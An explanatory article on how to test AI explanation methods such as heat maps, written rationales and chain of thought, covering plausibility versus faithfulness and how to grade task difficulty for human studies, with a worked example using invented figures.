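# Testing AI Explanations on Tasks That Are Easy and Hard for Humans

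## What an explanation test measures, and why difficulty matters

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. These models, especially neural networks, compute their outputs from very large numbers of learned values called weights, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from those values. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which are procedures that produce an explanation, such as a heat map over a photograph or a written reason. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes the hope that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether that reasoning is sound. But an explanation can itself be wrong, so the methods also need to be tested, and many of the tests use tasks that people find easy.

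In a typical case, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Saliency Visualizations with Gradual Extrapolation* (2021) presents heat maps of a golden retriever puppy photograph that highlight the areas that contributed most to the network's answer. The maps mark the eyes and nose but not the ears or most of the body. Anyone can see that the picture shows a dog and that the highlighted parts belong to its face, so the maps look right.

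Most readers can't check the same kind of map over a chest X-ray. A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that the heat map raised his confidence "because I can see what it saw". He could compare the coloured region with his own reading of the image, but a patient has no such reading to compare it with. The coloured region may also be in the wrong place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports a comparison in which heat-map tools consistently did worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. That result doesn't show whether the maps misreported the models or the models relied on something other than the disease, and a patient would notice neither problem.

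Even when the task is as easy for humans as recognising a dog, judging a heat map by eye is less reliable than it seems. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, a few layers at a time, and recomputed the heat maps for a picture of a small bird. With two common methods, the bird's shape stayed visible after several layers had been randomised. With a third, Guided Backpropagation, the map did not change at all. The randomised network can no longer recognise birds, so a map that still outlines one cannot show how the trained network recognised it. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test.

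### Kinds of explanation

Heat maps are a form of feature attribution, which scores parts of the input, such as pixels in an image or words in a text, by their importance to the output. One method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another, LIME, fits a much simpler model to the original model's behaviour around a single case and takes the scores from the simpler model.

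A written reason is a sentence or two justifying an answer. Sometimes a separate text generator, trained on reasons that people wrote, produces it, and the reason may then have no connection with what the model did. Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, so it can influence the answer. Other methods describe the activity inside the network, usually in terms of concepts a person would recognise. *ConSim* (2025) evaluates explanations of this kind, which score how important each concept in a set was to the model's outputs.

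These formats convey different information. A heat map shows where the evidence is but not how it leads to the answer. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, found the same gap in the passages people highlight as explanations.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confuse two qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what caused the model's output. Researchers often also measure simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict what the model will do.

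A well-known error shows that an explanation can be plausible, faithful or useful for prediction without being all three. *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms* recounts an experiment in which every training picture of a wolf had a snowy background. The model relied on the background, so it called a husky on snow a wolf. A heat map over the husky's muzzle and ears would be a plausible explanation, because a person would look there, but it would be unfaithful and would lead an observer to expect the same answer for a husky on grass. A heat map over the snow would be faithful and would help the observer predict the next answer, though few people would find snow a convincing reason to call an animal a wolf. A written reason that mentioned bare winter trees would also be unfaithful, yet it would predict the model's answers quite well as long as bare trees and snow appeared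 together. It would fail on a picture edited to remove the trees but keep the snow.

Because of that last failure, testers distinguish two versions of simulatability. In forward simulation, the observer receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it, the observer sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the model's output for an edited input. Doshi-Velez and Kim earlier used the term slightly differently, for asking people what they would have to change to get a different output.

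The score in either version is the share of correct predictions. It means little without a comparison, because an observer may guess the model's answers well from common sense. The important measure is uplift, which is how much better the same observer predicts with the explanation than without it. The observer can be a person or a program, and *ConSim* uses a language model.

Faithfulness is harder to score. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot judge it by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Testers can get around this problem with a planted behaviour, a rule or habit they train into a model so that they know the correct explanation in advance.

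The evidence is mixed on whether convincing explanations are also good ones. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data and found that users' ratings of explanation quality did not predict how much the explanations helped them anticipate the model's behavior. By contrast, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that plausibility and faithfulness rose together in explanations written by language models. The paper urges caution because the sample was small and a language model supplied the plausibility ratings. Its two datasets also contain everyday inference and common-sense questions, so the result may not apply to questions that readers cannot answer.

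### Levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do. An application-grounded test puts real users on the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. A human-grounded test gives lay people a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting a model's output. A functionally-grounded test involves no people and measures a formal property of the explanation, such as how few features it mentions. Each type of test costs less than the one before it but gives less direct evidence.

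They required a simplified task to keep the essence of the real one, which can include its difficulty. If the essence of the real task is that the user cannot tell whether the answer is right, a study that replaces X-rays with photographs of dogs does not meet this requirement, because participants can see for themselves whether the answer is right.

### Emulation and discovery tasks

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) distinguishes emulation tasks from discovery tasks, a distinction Tan took up a year later. In an emulation task, people supply the labels, and developers train the model to reproduce judgements that people already make well. Object recognition is the usual example. In a discovery task, the labels come from the world, such as the popularity of a tweet or the effect of a medical treatment, and the model can find patterns that people do not recognise.

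Lai and colleagues used a dataset of 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by paid writers. Participants who took a tutorial told the two apart about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two models reached 86.3% and 90.9%. One of the words associated with fakes was "Chicago", apparently because people who imagine a stay name the city, while real guests mention particular places. Few readers would work out this reason from seeing the word highlighted.

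Emulation and discovery tasks are ends of a continuum, and a task's place on it depends on the user. As Lai and colleagues noted, a model that emulates experts may offer discoveries to novices. A model trained on radiologists' labels therefore performs an emulation task from a radiologist's point of view and something close to a discovery task from a patient's. They also observed that studies of whether explanations improve people's decisions tend to use discovery tasks, since people need little help with emulation tasks.

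Tan also warned that, even on easy tasks, people who can give the right answer may not be able to explain it. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few could say in detail why. Human-written reasons are therefore a doubtful standard for judging explanations, even where human labels are reliable.

### What users bring to an explanation

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) formalized the distinction in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. For an input *x*, let *f(x)* be the correct answer and *g(x)* the model's answer. Understanding the task means knowing *f(x)*, understanding the model means being able to predict *g(x)*, and understanding the model's errors means knowing whether *f(x)* and *g(x)* differ. Chen and colleagues examined 32 papers that had measured human understanding in experiments and found that every quantitative measure concerned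 one of these three kinds of understanding.

Their argument starts from the fact that existing methods derive an explanation from the model alone. If the user has not seen the model's answer, the explanation can help the user predict it, whether the task is easy or hard. Once the user has seen the answer, they have to judge whether it is right. On a pure emulation task, the user already knows the correct answer, *f(x)*, and can spot an error by comparing the two, so they don't need the explanation. On a discovery task, the user does not know *f(x)*, and the explanation contains no information about it beyond what is already in the model's answer, so a user with no ideas about the subject can do no better than copy the model.

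It follows that human-AI team accuracy, the accuracy of the final decisions people make after seeing the AI's output, can exceed both the person's accuracy and the model's only if the person has some relevant intuition. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether the association is correct.

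Users can apply their intuition about relevance, noticing when a model relied on something that should not matter, such as a defendant's race. They can also use intuition about mechanism, noticing when a feature matters but the model has the direction of its effect wrong. Neither kind of intuition is sure to help. The word "Chicago" seems irrelevant to whether a review is honest, but a reader who rejected the model's answers for relying on it would discard correct ones.

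The proof covers single cases and assumes that the model's stated answer is the best it can offer. Chain of thought can break that assumption, because a language model may write correct reasoning and then make a mistake in the last line. A reader who catches the mistake still uses knowledge of the task to do so, so the main conclusion about intuition holds.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, who guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 from an age and an education level. Participants saw predictions and explanations that the researchers had constructed by hand. One group saw the real feature names, while the other saw "feature A" and "feature B" and so could use little of their own knowledge. The group without names agreed with the predictions 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the group with names. The size of the gap depends on the design, because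 half of the eight predictions contradicted what people were expected to believe about income. The experiment measured agreement, which is broader than overreliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong).

Comparing only participants who held the expected beliefs better isolates the effect of the explanation. Their agreement was 90.71% when the explanation matched those beliefs and 83.57% when it did not, although the predictions were the same. Chen and colleagues say the experiment does not directly validate their theorems. It does show that users can accept the same answer more often when its explanation fits what they already think.

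### Three senses of "hard"

A task is hard for the user when the intended users often fail it unaided, as most people do with fake reviews. It is hard for the model when the model often fails it, regardless of how well people do. The husky on snow was hard for the model but would be easy for most people. A test designer who picks problems the model often gets wrong may therefore choose ones that participants solve at a glance.

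The time and effort a user needs to check whether an answer is right can differ from the difficulty of solving the task. *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks* gives an example. Most cardiologists have difficulty telling two models of pacemaker apart on an X-ray. A heat map marked the feature that distinguishes them, and once someone had pointed it out, people found the distinction straightforward. For such a task, an explanation can make the answer to a hard problem easy to check.

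Other answers remain hard to check whatever the explanation highlights. A reader of a hotel review has no practical way to find out whether the writer stayed at the hotel, but the researchers know because they commissioned the fake reviews. This suits a study because the participants face the real difficulty and the testers can still score them. *To explain or not to explain?* points out that in some medical cases clinicians may not agree on the correct answer, and then the testers cannot score accuracy.

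Peter Hase and Owen Shen, who summarised 70 papers on interpretability in 2021, favoured testing whether explanations improve the performance of a human-AI team on tasks that are hard for humans or AI alone. Chen and colleagues' argument suggests why such tasks are informative. Where people already do well unaided, an explanation has little room to improve their decisions, and where the model is nearly always right, they can just follow it. But the argument also implies that a task can be too hard for the user, because someone with no relevant knowledge can't tell when the model is wrong. The useful tasks are ones where users often fail but know enough to recognise some of the model's mistakes.

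Better team performance would still not show that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words, distrust the highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though neither showed what the model had relied on.

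## What easy, human-judged tasks can show

On an easy task, testers can use human judgement as the standard for an explanation. They can ask people to mark the part of an input that justifies the right answer, then measure how closely the explanation matches those marks. Or they can show people explanations and ask which they prefer or trust. Both procedures are common, but either can give a false explanation a better score than a true one.

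### Scoring an explanation against human marks

For text, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets in which people marked rationales, the words or sentences that support the right answer. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a film review is positive or negative, and the rationales are phrases that express the reviewer's opinion.

DeYoung and colleagues' main measure is intersection over union (IOU), the number of words that the model's rationale and the human one share, divided by the number of words that appear in either. An IOU above 0.5 counts as a match. They turn the matches into an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's passages that match a human passage) with recall (the share of human passages that the model found). They also calculate F1 word by word, which gives credit for shared words that are too scattered to form a matching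 passage.

For images, the usual test is the pointing game, which *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) calls widely adopted. Annotators draw a box around each object, and a heat map scores a hit if its hottest point falls inside the right box. The version in *There and Back Again* (2020) allows a 15-pixel margin and averages the results over the object classes. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes an energy-based variant, which measures how much of the map's total heat lies inside the box. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that the highlights in a hate-speech dataset could also serve as ground truth for explanations.

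Suppose the classifier that learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them correctly labels a new photograph of a wolf on snow. If we divide the photograph into 100 equal squares, 40 lie inside the annotator's box around the wolf. An unfaithful heat map highlights 30 squares, all on the wolf and inside the box. Together the map and the box cover 40 squares, so the IOU is 30/40 = 0.75. A faithful map also highlights 30 squares, but they show snow, and only 5 of them fall inside the box, between the wolf's legs. Together the map and the box cover 40 + 30 − 5 = 65 squares, so the IOU is 5/65, or about 0.08.

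The false map therefore counts as a match and the true one does not. The energy-based pointing game ranks the maps the same way. If each map spreads its heat evenly over the highlighted squares, the false map scores 1.00 and the true one 5/30, or about 0.17. The annotator marked the wolf's position without knowing anything about the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects to every measure of this type because the human knowledge behind the score is independent of the model.

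Real systems can also combine faithful explanations with very low overlap scores. In a design by Lei and colleagues, one model selects snippets of a text and a second model answers from those snippets alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such explanations as faithful by construction because the second model sees nothing else, although the design does not explain why the first model chose those snippets. *Why do you think that?* (2020) reports that a version trained without human rationales scored 92.0 out of 100 at classifying film reviews but only 1.2 on IOU F1. Its word-by-word F1 was 32.2, so it selected many of the words that people had marked. A second system, which learned from human rationales, scored 7.5 on IOU F1 and 14.5 word by word. Which system ranks first therefore depends on which overlap score a tester uses.

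Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, list three possible causes of a mismatch between an explanation and human rationales: the explanation method may be poor, the model may be inaccurate, or the model may reason differently from people. We cannot tell from the score alone which cause applies. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that misses in the pointing game may even be the most informative cases, since they can reveal that a classifier uses the background.

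One remedy is to add a test that doesn't depend on human opinion. DeYoung and colleagues delete the model's rationale from the input and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. If blanking out the highlighted snow lowered the probability of "wolf" from 0.90 to 0.30, the faithful map would score 0.60. If blanking out the highlighted parts of the wolf lowered it only to 0.88, the unfaithful map would score 0.02. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends combining a test of what affects the classifier with the pointing game, because a disagreement between them can reveal an effective strategy that people would not expect. However, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) points out that deletion may leave an input that is no longer meaningful to the model, whose output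 can then change because of the damage itself. Testers can avoid this problem by using a planted behaviour instead.

### The limits of human rationales

Overlap scores also depend on how good the human marks are. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 for checking factual claims. They have no figure for their dataset of clinical trial reports, where doctors marked the evidence and most readers could not check the marks themselves. They expected the doctors to agree but did not pay for a second set of marks to test this.

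The instructions given to annotators also affect how an explanation scores. Tan compared two projects on the sentiment of reviews. One asked annotators for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, while the other asked for every word that reflected the sentiment. The same explanation could include all the marked words in the first project and leave out most of them in the second. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and found that highlighting instructions typically ask for enough evidence to justify the answer, not all of it. An explanation then loses precision if it includes real evidence that the annotators didn't mark.

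People can also give bad reasons for correct answers, even on very easy tasks. Tan cites a dataset in which annotators explained why one sentence follows from another. One annotator had to explain why a sentence about bikers on a stone road, with spectators watching, implies that the bikers are on a stone road. The annotator wrote that the spectators implied a bike competition, which is irrelevant to whether the bikers are on a stone road.

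Tan argues more broadly that people write explanations even for wrong labels and for tasks they do badly. A fluent human explanation is therefore not evidence that its writer knew the answer. He adds that people often report their own thinking inaccurately. In admissions decisions, for example, they may cite legitimate information to justify a preference that is based on race. A dataset of such explanations would omit the real reason for the preference.

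Harbecke extends the argument to tasks such as Go and chess, where programs outperform every human. Features that human experts mark cannot be the standard for explaining how the programs achieve this. Two of his other objections also apply to weaker models. When a model gives a wrong answer, a correct explanation may point to features that no expert would select. Experts can also miss features that predict the right answer. In the hotel reviews that Lai and colleagues used, an annotator looking for signs of a fake would probably leave the word "Chicago" unmarked, so a faithful explanation that highlighted it would lose points.

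Harbecke's argument rules out using human rationales as the standard for judging explanations of superhuman play, but it still allows other tests with people, such as measuring whether an explanation helps a chess player predict the program's next move.

### Preferences and performance

Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between overlap scores and human-AI team accuracy, so a good overlap score doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Asking people to rate explanations avoids the need for human rationales, but the ratings can change with the task the raters are doing.

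In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed participants photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four photographs of meals it had classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, participants saw the explanation and the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision users would really face. In the second experiment, other participants saw the AI's answer and explanation and judged the fat content themselves.

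In the proxy task, 62% of participants preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the real task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. Trust reversed in the same way. Yet the ingredient lists led to more overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants gave the same wrong answer 52% of the time with the lists and 37% of the time with the similar meals. This difference did not appear in the proxy task, where participants predicted the AI's decisions correctly 64% of the time with either type of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

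They attribute the reversal to mental effort. Nobody can do the proxy task without studying the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can skip it and accept the AI's answer. But the proxy task also revealed the correct answer, which removed a real difficulty, since the 18 participants who judged the meals without AI were right only 46% of the time. A smaller study helps separate the effect of effort from the effect of knowing the answer. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, without knowing the fat content, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most participants had in the proxy task. This fits the effort account, since talking through a decision makes people attend to the explanation, but eleven people are too few to settle the question.

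Ratings are still useful because, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest, trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI's advice. A preference study can therefore support a claim about what people would choose to use, but not about which explanation will help them catch errors.

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, found a similar gap with written reasons for answers to common-sense questions. They trained one small language model only to write reasons and another to choose the answers as well. Three of the researchers then judged whether each reason led validly to its answer. They accepted 28.5% of the reasons from the first model and 10.7% of those from the second. A separate classifier then answered the questions using the reasons. It was right 46.0% of the time with the better-rated reasons and 46.8% with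 the worse-rated ones, compared with 33.8% without reasons.

The user in this experiment was a program, so the result does not show that people would find the two sets of reasons equally useful. How much a reason helps a program is also a doubtful measure of its quality. The classifier reached 94.5% with human-written reasons, although the raters accepted only 49% of those reasons as valid. Some of the reasons just stated that an option was incorrect, which reveals the answer without explaining it. Kunz and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models might lead to different conclusions.

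### When people's beliefs do the work

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of by its logic. For example, people reject the valid argument "No animals can fly; birds are animals; so birds can't fly", which has a false first premise, more often than an argument of the same form about cats. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) tested whether this bias affects studies of AI explanations.

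The models answered questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. A strong model usually answered as a person would. A medium model scored about 20 F1 points lower but still made roughly human-like choices. A third model followed an absurd rule of finding the last word of the question in the passage and giving it as the answer. Participants saw explanations from two models side by side and had to say which model would perform better. The explanations highlighted the words that mattered most according to either plain gradients or integrated gradients. Plain gradients measure how the output responds to a slight change in each word's numerical representation. Integrated gradients add up such measurements along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

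| Models compared | Correct choices with plain gradients | Correct choices with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model and absurd rule | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Strong model and medium model | 0.85 | 0.52 |

When one model followed the absurd rule, both methods worked well and did not differ significantly. Participants only had to notice which model's highlighted words were sensible. When both models roughly matched human beliefs, participants using integrated gradients scored close to 0.50, the level expected from guessing. They complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant in half of their comments, compared with about 15% for plain gradients.

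González and colleagues also asked people to predict the models' answers. For the strong model, participants were right 84% of the time with integrated gradients and 79% with plain gradients. For the absurd rule, plain gradients did better, with 69% correct predictions against 58% for integrated gradients. Researchers who tested only the strong model would therefore have recommended integrated gradients. Without any explanation, participants predicted the absurd rule's answer only 16% of the time and gave the true answer 48% of the time. They were evidently answering the question themselves and assuming that the model would agree.

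The two experiments show that a ranking of explanation methods can depend on how closely the tested model resembles a person. A designer who wants to claim that explanations help people choose between models should therefore include reasonable models that differ in quality, since the easy comparison only shows that people can spot a broken model. Neither experiment shows which method is more faithful. González and colleagues note that integrated gradients may describe the model more accurately and that engineers might make better use of words that lay participants found irrelevant.

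### The case for easy tasks

Testing whether explanations help people spot a broken model is still worthwhile. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did this with product reviews. They trained one classifier properly and stopped training another after one pass through the data, so its F1 score was 0.81 instead of 0.90. Participants saw a review that both classifiers had labelled the same way, with the most important words for each classifier highlighted, and chose the more reasonable classifier. People can do this because they know which words express an opinion about a product. If a method cannot reveal a clearly worse model on this task, a tester has little reason to expect it to help the same users with X-rays. If it succeeds, the tester can conclude that the method exposes poor reasoning to people who can recognize good reasoning.

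Easy tasks are also cheap, because almost anyone can take part. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 people for the proxy task at $2 each ($400 in total) and 113 for the real one at $5 each ($565). Expert judgements are scarcer. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) had to rely on ratings that a single clinician had given for an earlier study, and missing records made that analysis difficult to reproduce. It is sensible to use an easy task to find faults in the instructions or the display before asking for a doctor's time. But low cost does not justify a proxy question, since Buçinca and colleagues could watch people make the actual decision for only $165 more.

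The pointing game can similarly serve as a check on new methods. *Ablation Path Saliency* argues that if existing methods score highly on a classifier, the classifier probably relies largely on the objects themselves, so a useful new method should score about as well. A much lower score then suggests a fault in the method. But slightly outscoring the other top methods is very weak evidence that a method is more faithful, because a faithful method should lose some points when the classifier relies partly on backgrounds.

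Overlap with human annotations is a fair measure when the aim is for the model to reason as people do. A company that moderates hate speech may want its classifier to flag posts for abuse, not for naming a minority group. The phrases that people mark as abusive then specify what the model should use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes agreement with human expectations among the goals for an explanation.

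Even then, the tester first needs separate evidence that the explanation method is faithful. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports the criticism that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable evaluates the model, not the explanation's faithfulness. High overlap on its own shows only that the explanation looks the way people expect. If the method is faithful, high overlap also shows that the model uses much the same evidence as people. Low overlap shows that it does not, so the snow map's score of 0.08 would be an accurate warning about the wolf classifier.

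## Choosing tasks and grading how hard they are

To find out whether an explanation method still works when people don't already know the answer, a tester needs items that range from easy to hard. Sorting them by intuition is risky because an item can be hard in one sense and easy in another. It is safer to measure how often users get each item right, how often the model does, how long the item takes to solve and to check, and whether experts agree on the answer.

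### Measuring each item

The most important measure of an item's difficulty is how accurately the intended users answer it without help. The tester recruits people like those who will use the system and has them answer each item without seeing the model's answer. They can use any reference works they would have in real life, but no AI. They should not take part in the main study, because they have already seen the items. Twenty-five people per item are enough for a rough grade. If half of all users can answer an item, the share of a 25-person sample who answer it correctly will usually fall between 30% and 70%.

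The cut-off for "hard" should be a fixed score, not a rank. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares how hard people and language models find it to judge summaries, and counts a judgement as hard if it is above the group's median difficulty. This works for comparing the two groups. Judging whether a summary was consistent with its source was hard in 74.7% of cases for the models and 50.8% for people, while judging coherence was hard in 34.8% for the models and 57.3% for people. But a median split labels about half of all cases hard even if the group rarely fails, so testers cannot use it to determine whether users need help.

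If each participant answers only some of the items, raw percentages can also mislead, because the stronger participants may get the harder items. Item response theory, a standard tool in educational testing, corrects for this. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each participant an ability *θ* and each item a difficulty *β*. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(*β* − *θ*)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is two units higher. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit everyone's answers.

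Estimating difficulty from the items themselves can save money, but the estimates may not show how hard the items are for language models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied the Rasch model to six datasets, with thousands of language models in place of students. It compared the results with common signs of human difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and answer length, and found mostly weak correlations or none. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for the models in one set of maths problems and −0.08 in another. Because these signs don't directly measure how people perform, the study may overstate the difference between people and models. On competition maths, *RIDE* (2025) found a moderate correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and the models' accuracy.

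Asking a language model how hard people will find an item doesn't work well either. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates on medical and school exams were also too low, and agreed more with one another than with the human results. Averaging several models' estimates would therefore leave much of the error in place.

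The tester runs the model several times on each item, because its answer can vary, and uses the share of correct runs to measure how hard the item is for that model. This measure matters especially in tests of chain of thought. The tester also stores the answer and explanation from one run to show to participants, so the choice of run determines whether they see a right or a wrong answer.

The tester needs to time solving and checking separately. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people several minutes by hand, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. To measure how hard checking is, the tester shows people proposed answers, half of them wrong, without explanations, and records both the time and the verdict. The verdict matters because a quick check doesn't show that a task is easy to check if the person missed the error.

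Finally, several experts answer each item independently. If they disagree, the item may be ambiguous rather than hard. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of language models that mark short written answers, found that disagreement between human markers on an item did not reliably predict that models would mark it badly. It recommends using human agreement to check the quality of the labels, not to predict how a model will do. A tester can likewise treat disagreement as a reason to repair or drop an item.

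Experts don't have to give the same reasons, though. Tan notes that everyday explanations are always incomplete, so two experts can give different parts of the same justification. In some discovery tasks, such as detecting fake hotel reviews, the tester doesn't need expert agreement because the correct answers are on record.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Two items with the same unaided accuracy can be hard for different reasons, and the reason affects what an explanation can do for the user.

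A task can be hard for users because they lack knowledge. GPQA, a benchmark released in 2023, is a set of multiple-choice science questions written by experts. One sample question in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a page where an independent testing company publishes models' scores, lists mutations in four proteins and asks which a father is least likely to pass on to his children. An expert knows that the gene for one of the four proteins is in mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. An explanation that stated this would give a lay reader a fact to look up.

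Other items are hard for people because they require too much computation. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes shuffled-objects puzzles, in which several people each hold an object and swap in pairs, and the solver must say what one of them holds at the end. Each swap is trivial, but human solvers lose track when there are many. An explanation can list who holds what after each swap, so the reader can check one step at a time.

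Some tasks depend on patterns that people cannot perceive. Highlighting "Chicago" in the fake hotel reviews helps less than marking the right feature did on the pacemaker X-rays, because the pattern only appears across hundreds of reviews, so nobody can confirm it from one.

In the remaining cases, nobody knows a method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 model announcement, describes a result about prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to lower it to 186. No expert could have supplied a solution in advance, and unaided accuracy would have been zero for both specialists and lay people. For such problems, it is more useful to grade how hard an answer is to check, since a specialist can work through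 a published proof and most other people cannot.

A tester can often find out why a task is hard by changing one condition at a time in the pilot. If users succeed once they have a textbook, they lacked knowledge. If they succeed with more time and a pencil, they had trouble with the computation. If neither helps but a short training session does, they probably needed to learn what to look for.

### An example suite

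Suppose a company has a model that tells home carers whether a patient can safely take two medicines together and gives a short written reason. A tester writes 400 such questions. The numbers in this example are invented.

The tester drops the 40 questions that pharmacists disagree about. Of the other 360, the tester calls a question easy if at least 90% of carers get it right unaided and hard if at most 60% do, which is close to the 50% they would get by guessing. That gives 140 easy questions and 120 hard ones, and the tester sets aside the 100 in between. The model's stored answer is wrong on 7 of the easy questions (5%) and 36 of the hard ones (30%).

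Seven wrongly answered easy questions are too few to study how carers respond to such mistakes. The tester needs 23 more, and at an error rate of 5% has to write about 460 more easy questions to get them. The tester then selects 30 questions for each of four cells.

| Cell (invented figures) | Carers right unaided | Model right over repeated runs | Time to solve | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
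| Easy for the carer, model right | 97% | 98% | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Easy for the carer, model wrong | 94% | 12% | 12 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Hard for the carer, model right | 54% | 91% | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Hard for the carer, model wrong | 53% | 15% | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |

In the main study, one group of carers sees the model's answers and another sees the answers with explanations. The difference in accuracy between the two groups is the uplift from the explanations.

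When the model answers an easy question correctly, the study can show whether explanations do harm, since a confusing one could make carers doubt the answer. When the model gets an easy question wrong, the study shows whether explanations help carers notice the mistake or lead them to accept it despite what they know. For example, a carer may know that two cold remedies both contain paracetamol and still accept a fluent explanation of why taking them together is safe.

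On hard questions, comparing carers' decisions with and without explanations shows whether explanations help them accept good advice when the model is right, and measures overreliance when it is wrong. The tester needs both results to interpret either one. Suppose that when the model is right, carers make the correct decision 80% of the time with the answer alone and 92% with the explanation, but when it is wrong, their accuracy falls from 30% to 18%. The explanations have made carers accept the model's answer 12 percentage points more often in both cases, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

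A study that drew its questions at random from the hard ones would miss this. The model was right on 70% of those questions, so human-AI team accuracy would rise from 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% without explanations to 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 18% = 69.8% with them. The explanations would seem to help by almost five points, but carers who accepted every answer without reading anything would score 70%.

### What else changes as items get harder

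The model's error rate can distort a comparison between easy and hard questions. In the original pool, carers who accepted every answer would be right on 95% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones. A tester might conclude that explanations work less well on hard questions, even though the carers had ignored them. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each level prevents this mistake, but participants then see the model fail half the time and may become more suspicious than real users would. To reduce this suspicion, the tester can add questions that the model got right, leave them out of the comparison and tell participants the overall error rate.

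The format of the items may also change with difficulty. *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on Olympiad-style science problems and 25% on research tasks. The research tasks are probably harder, but they are also graded differently, with a detailed rubric that gives credit for the process of solving the problem. If people made less use of explanations on the research tasks, a tester could not tell whether difficulty or format was the reason. It is better to vary one feature within a single format, for example by adding swaps to the shuffled-objects puzzle or enlarging a maze.

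Differences between the levels are easy to overlook. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) describes a method that could help find them. The method repeatedly shows a language model samples of easy and hard questions and asks it to propose what distinguishes them. The model's proposals predicted the difficulty of new questions at least as well as other automatic methods did. A tester could use this method on a finished suite. If the hard items are best described as longer or containing more numbers, the easy items need rewriting to match.

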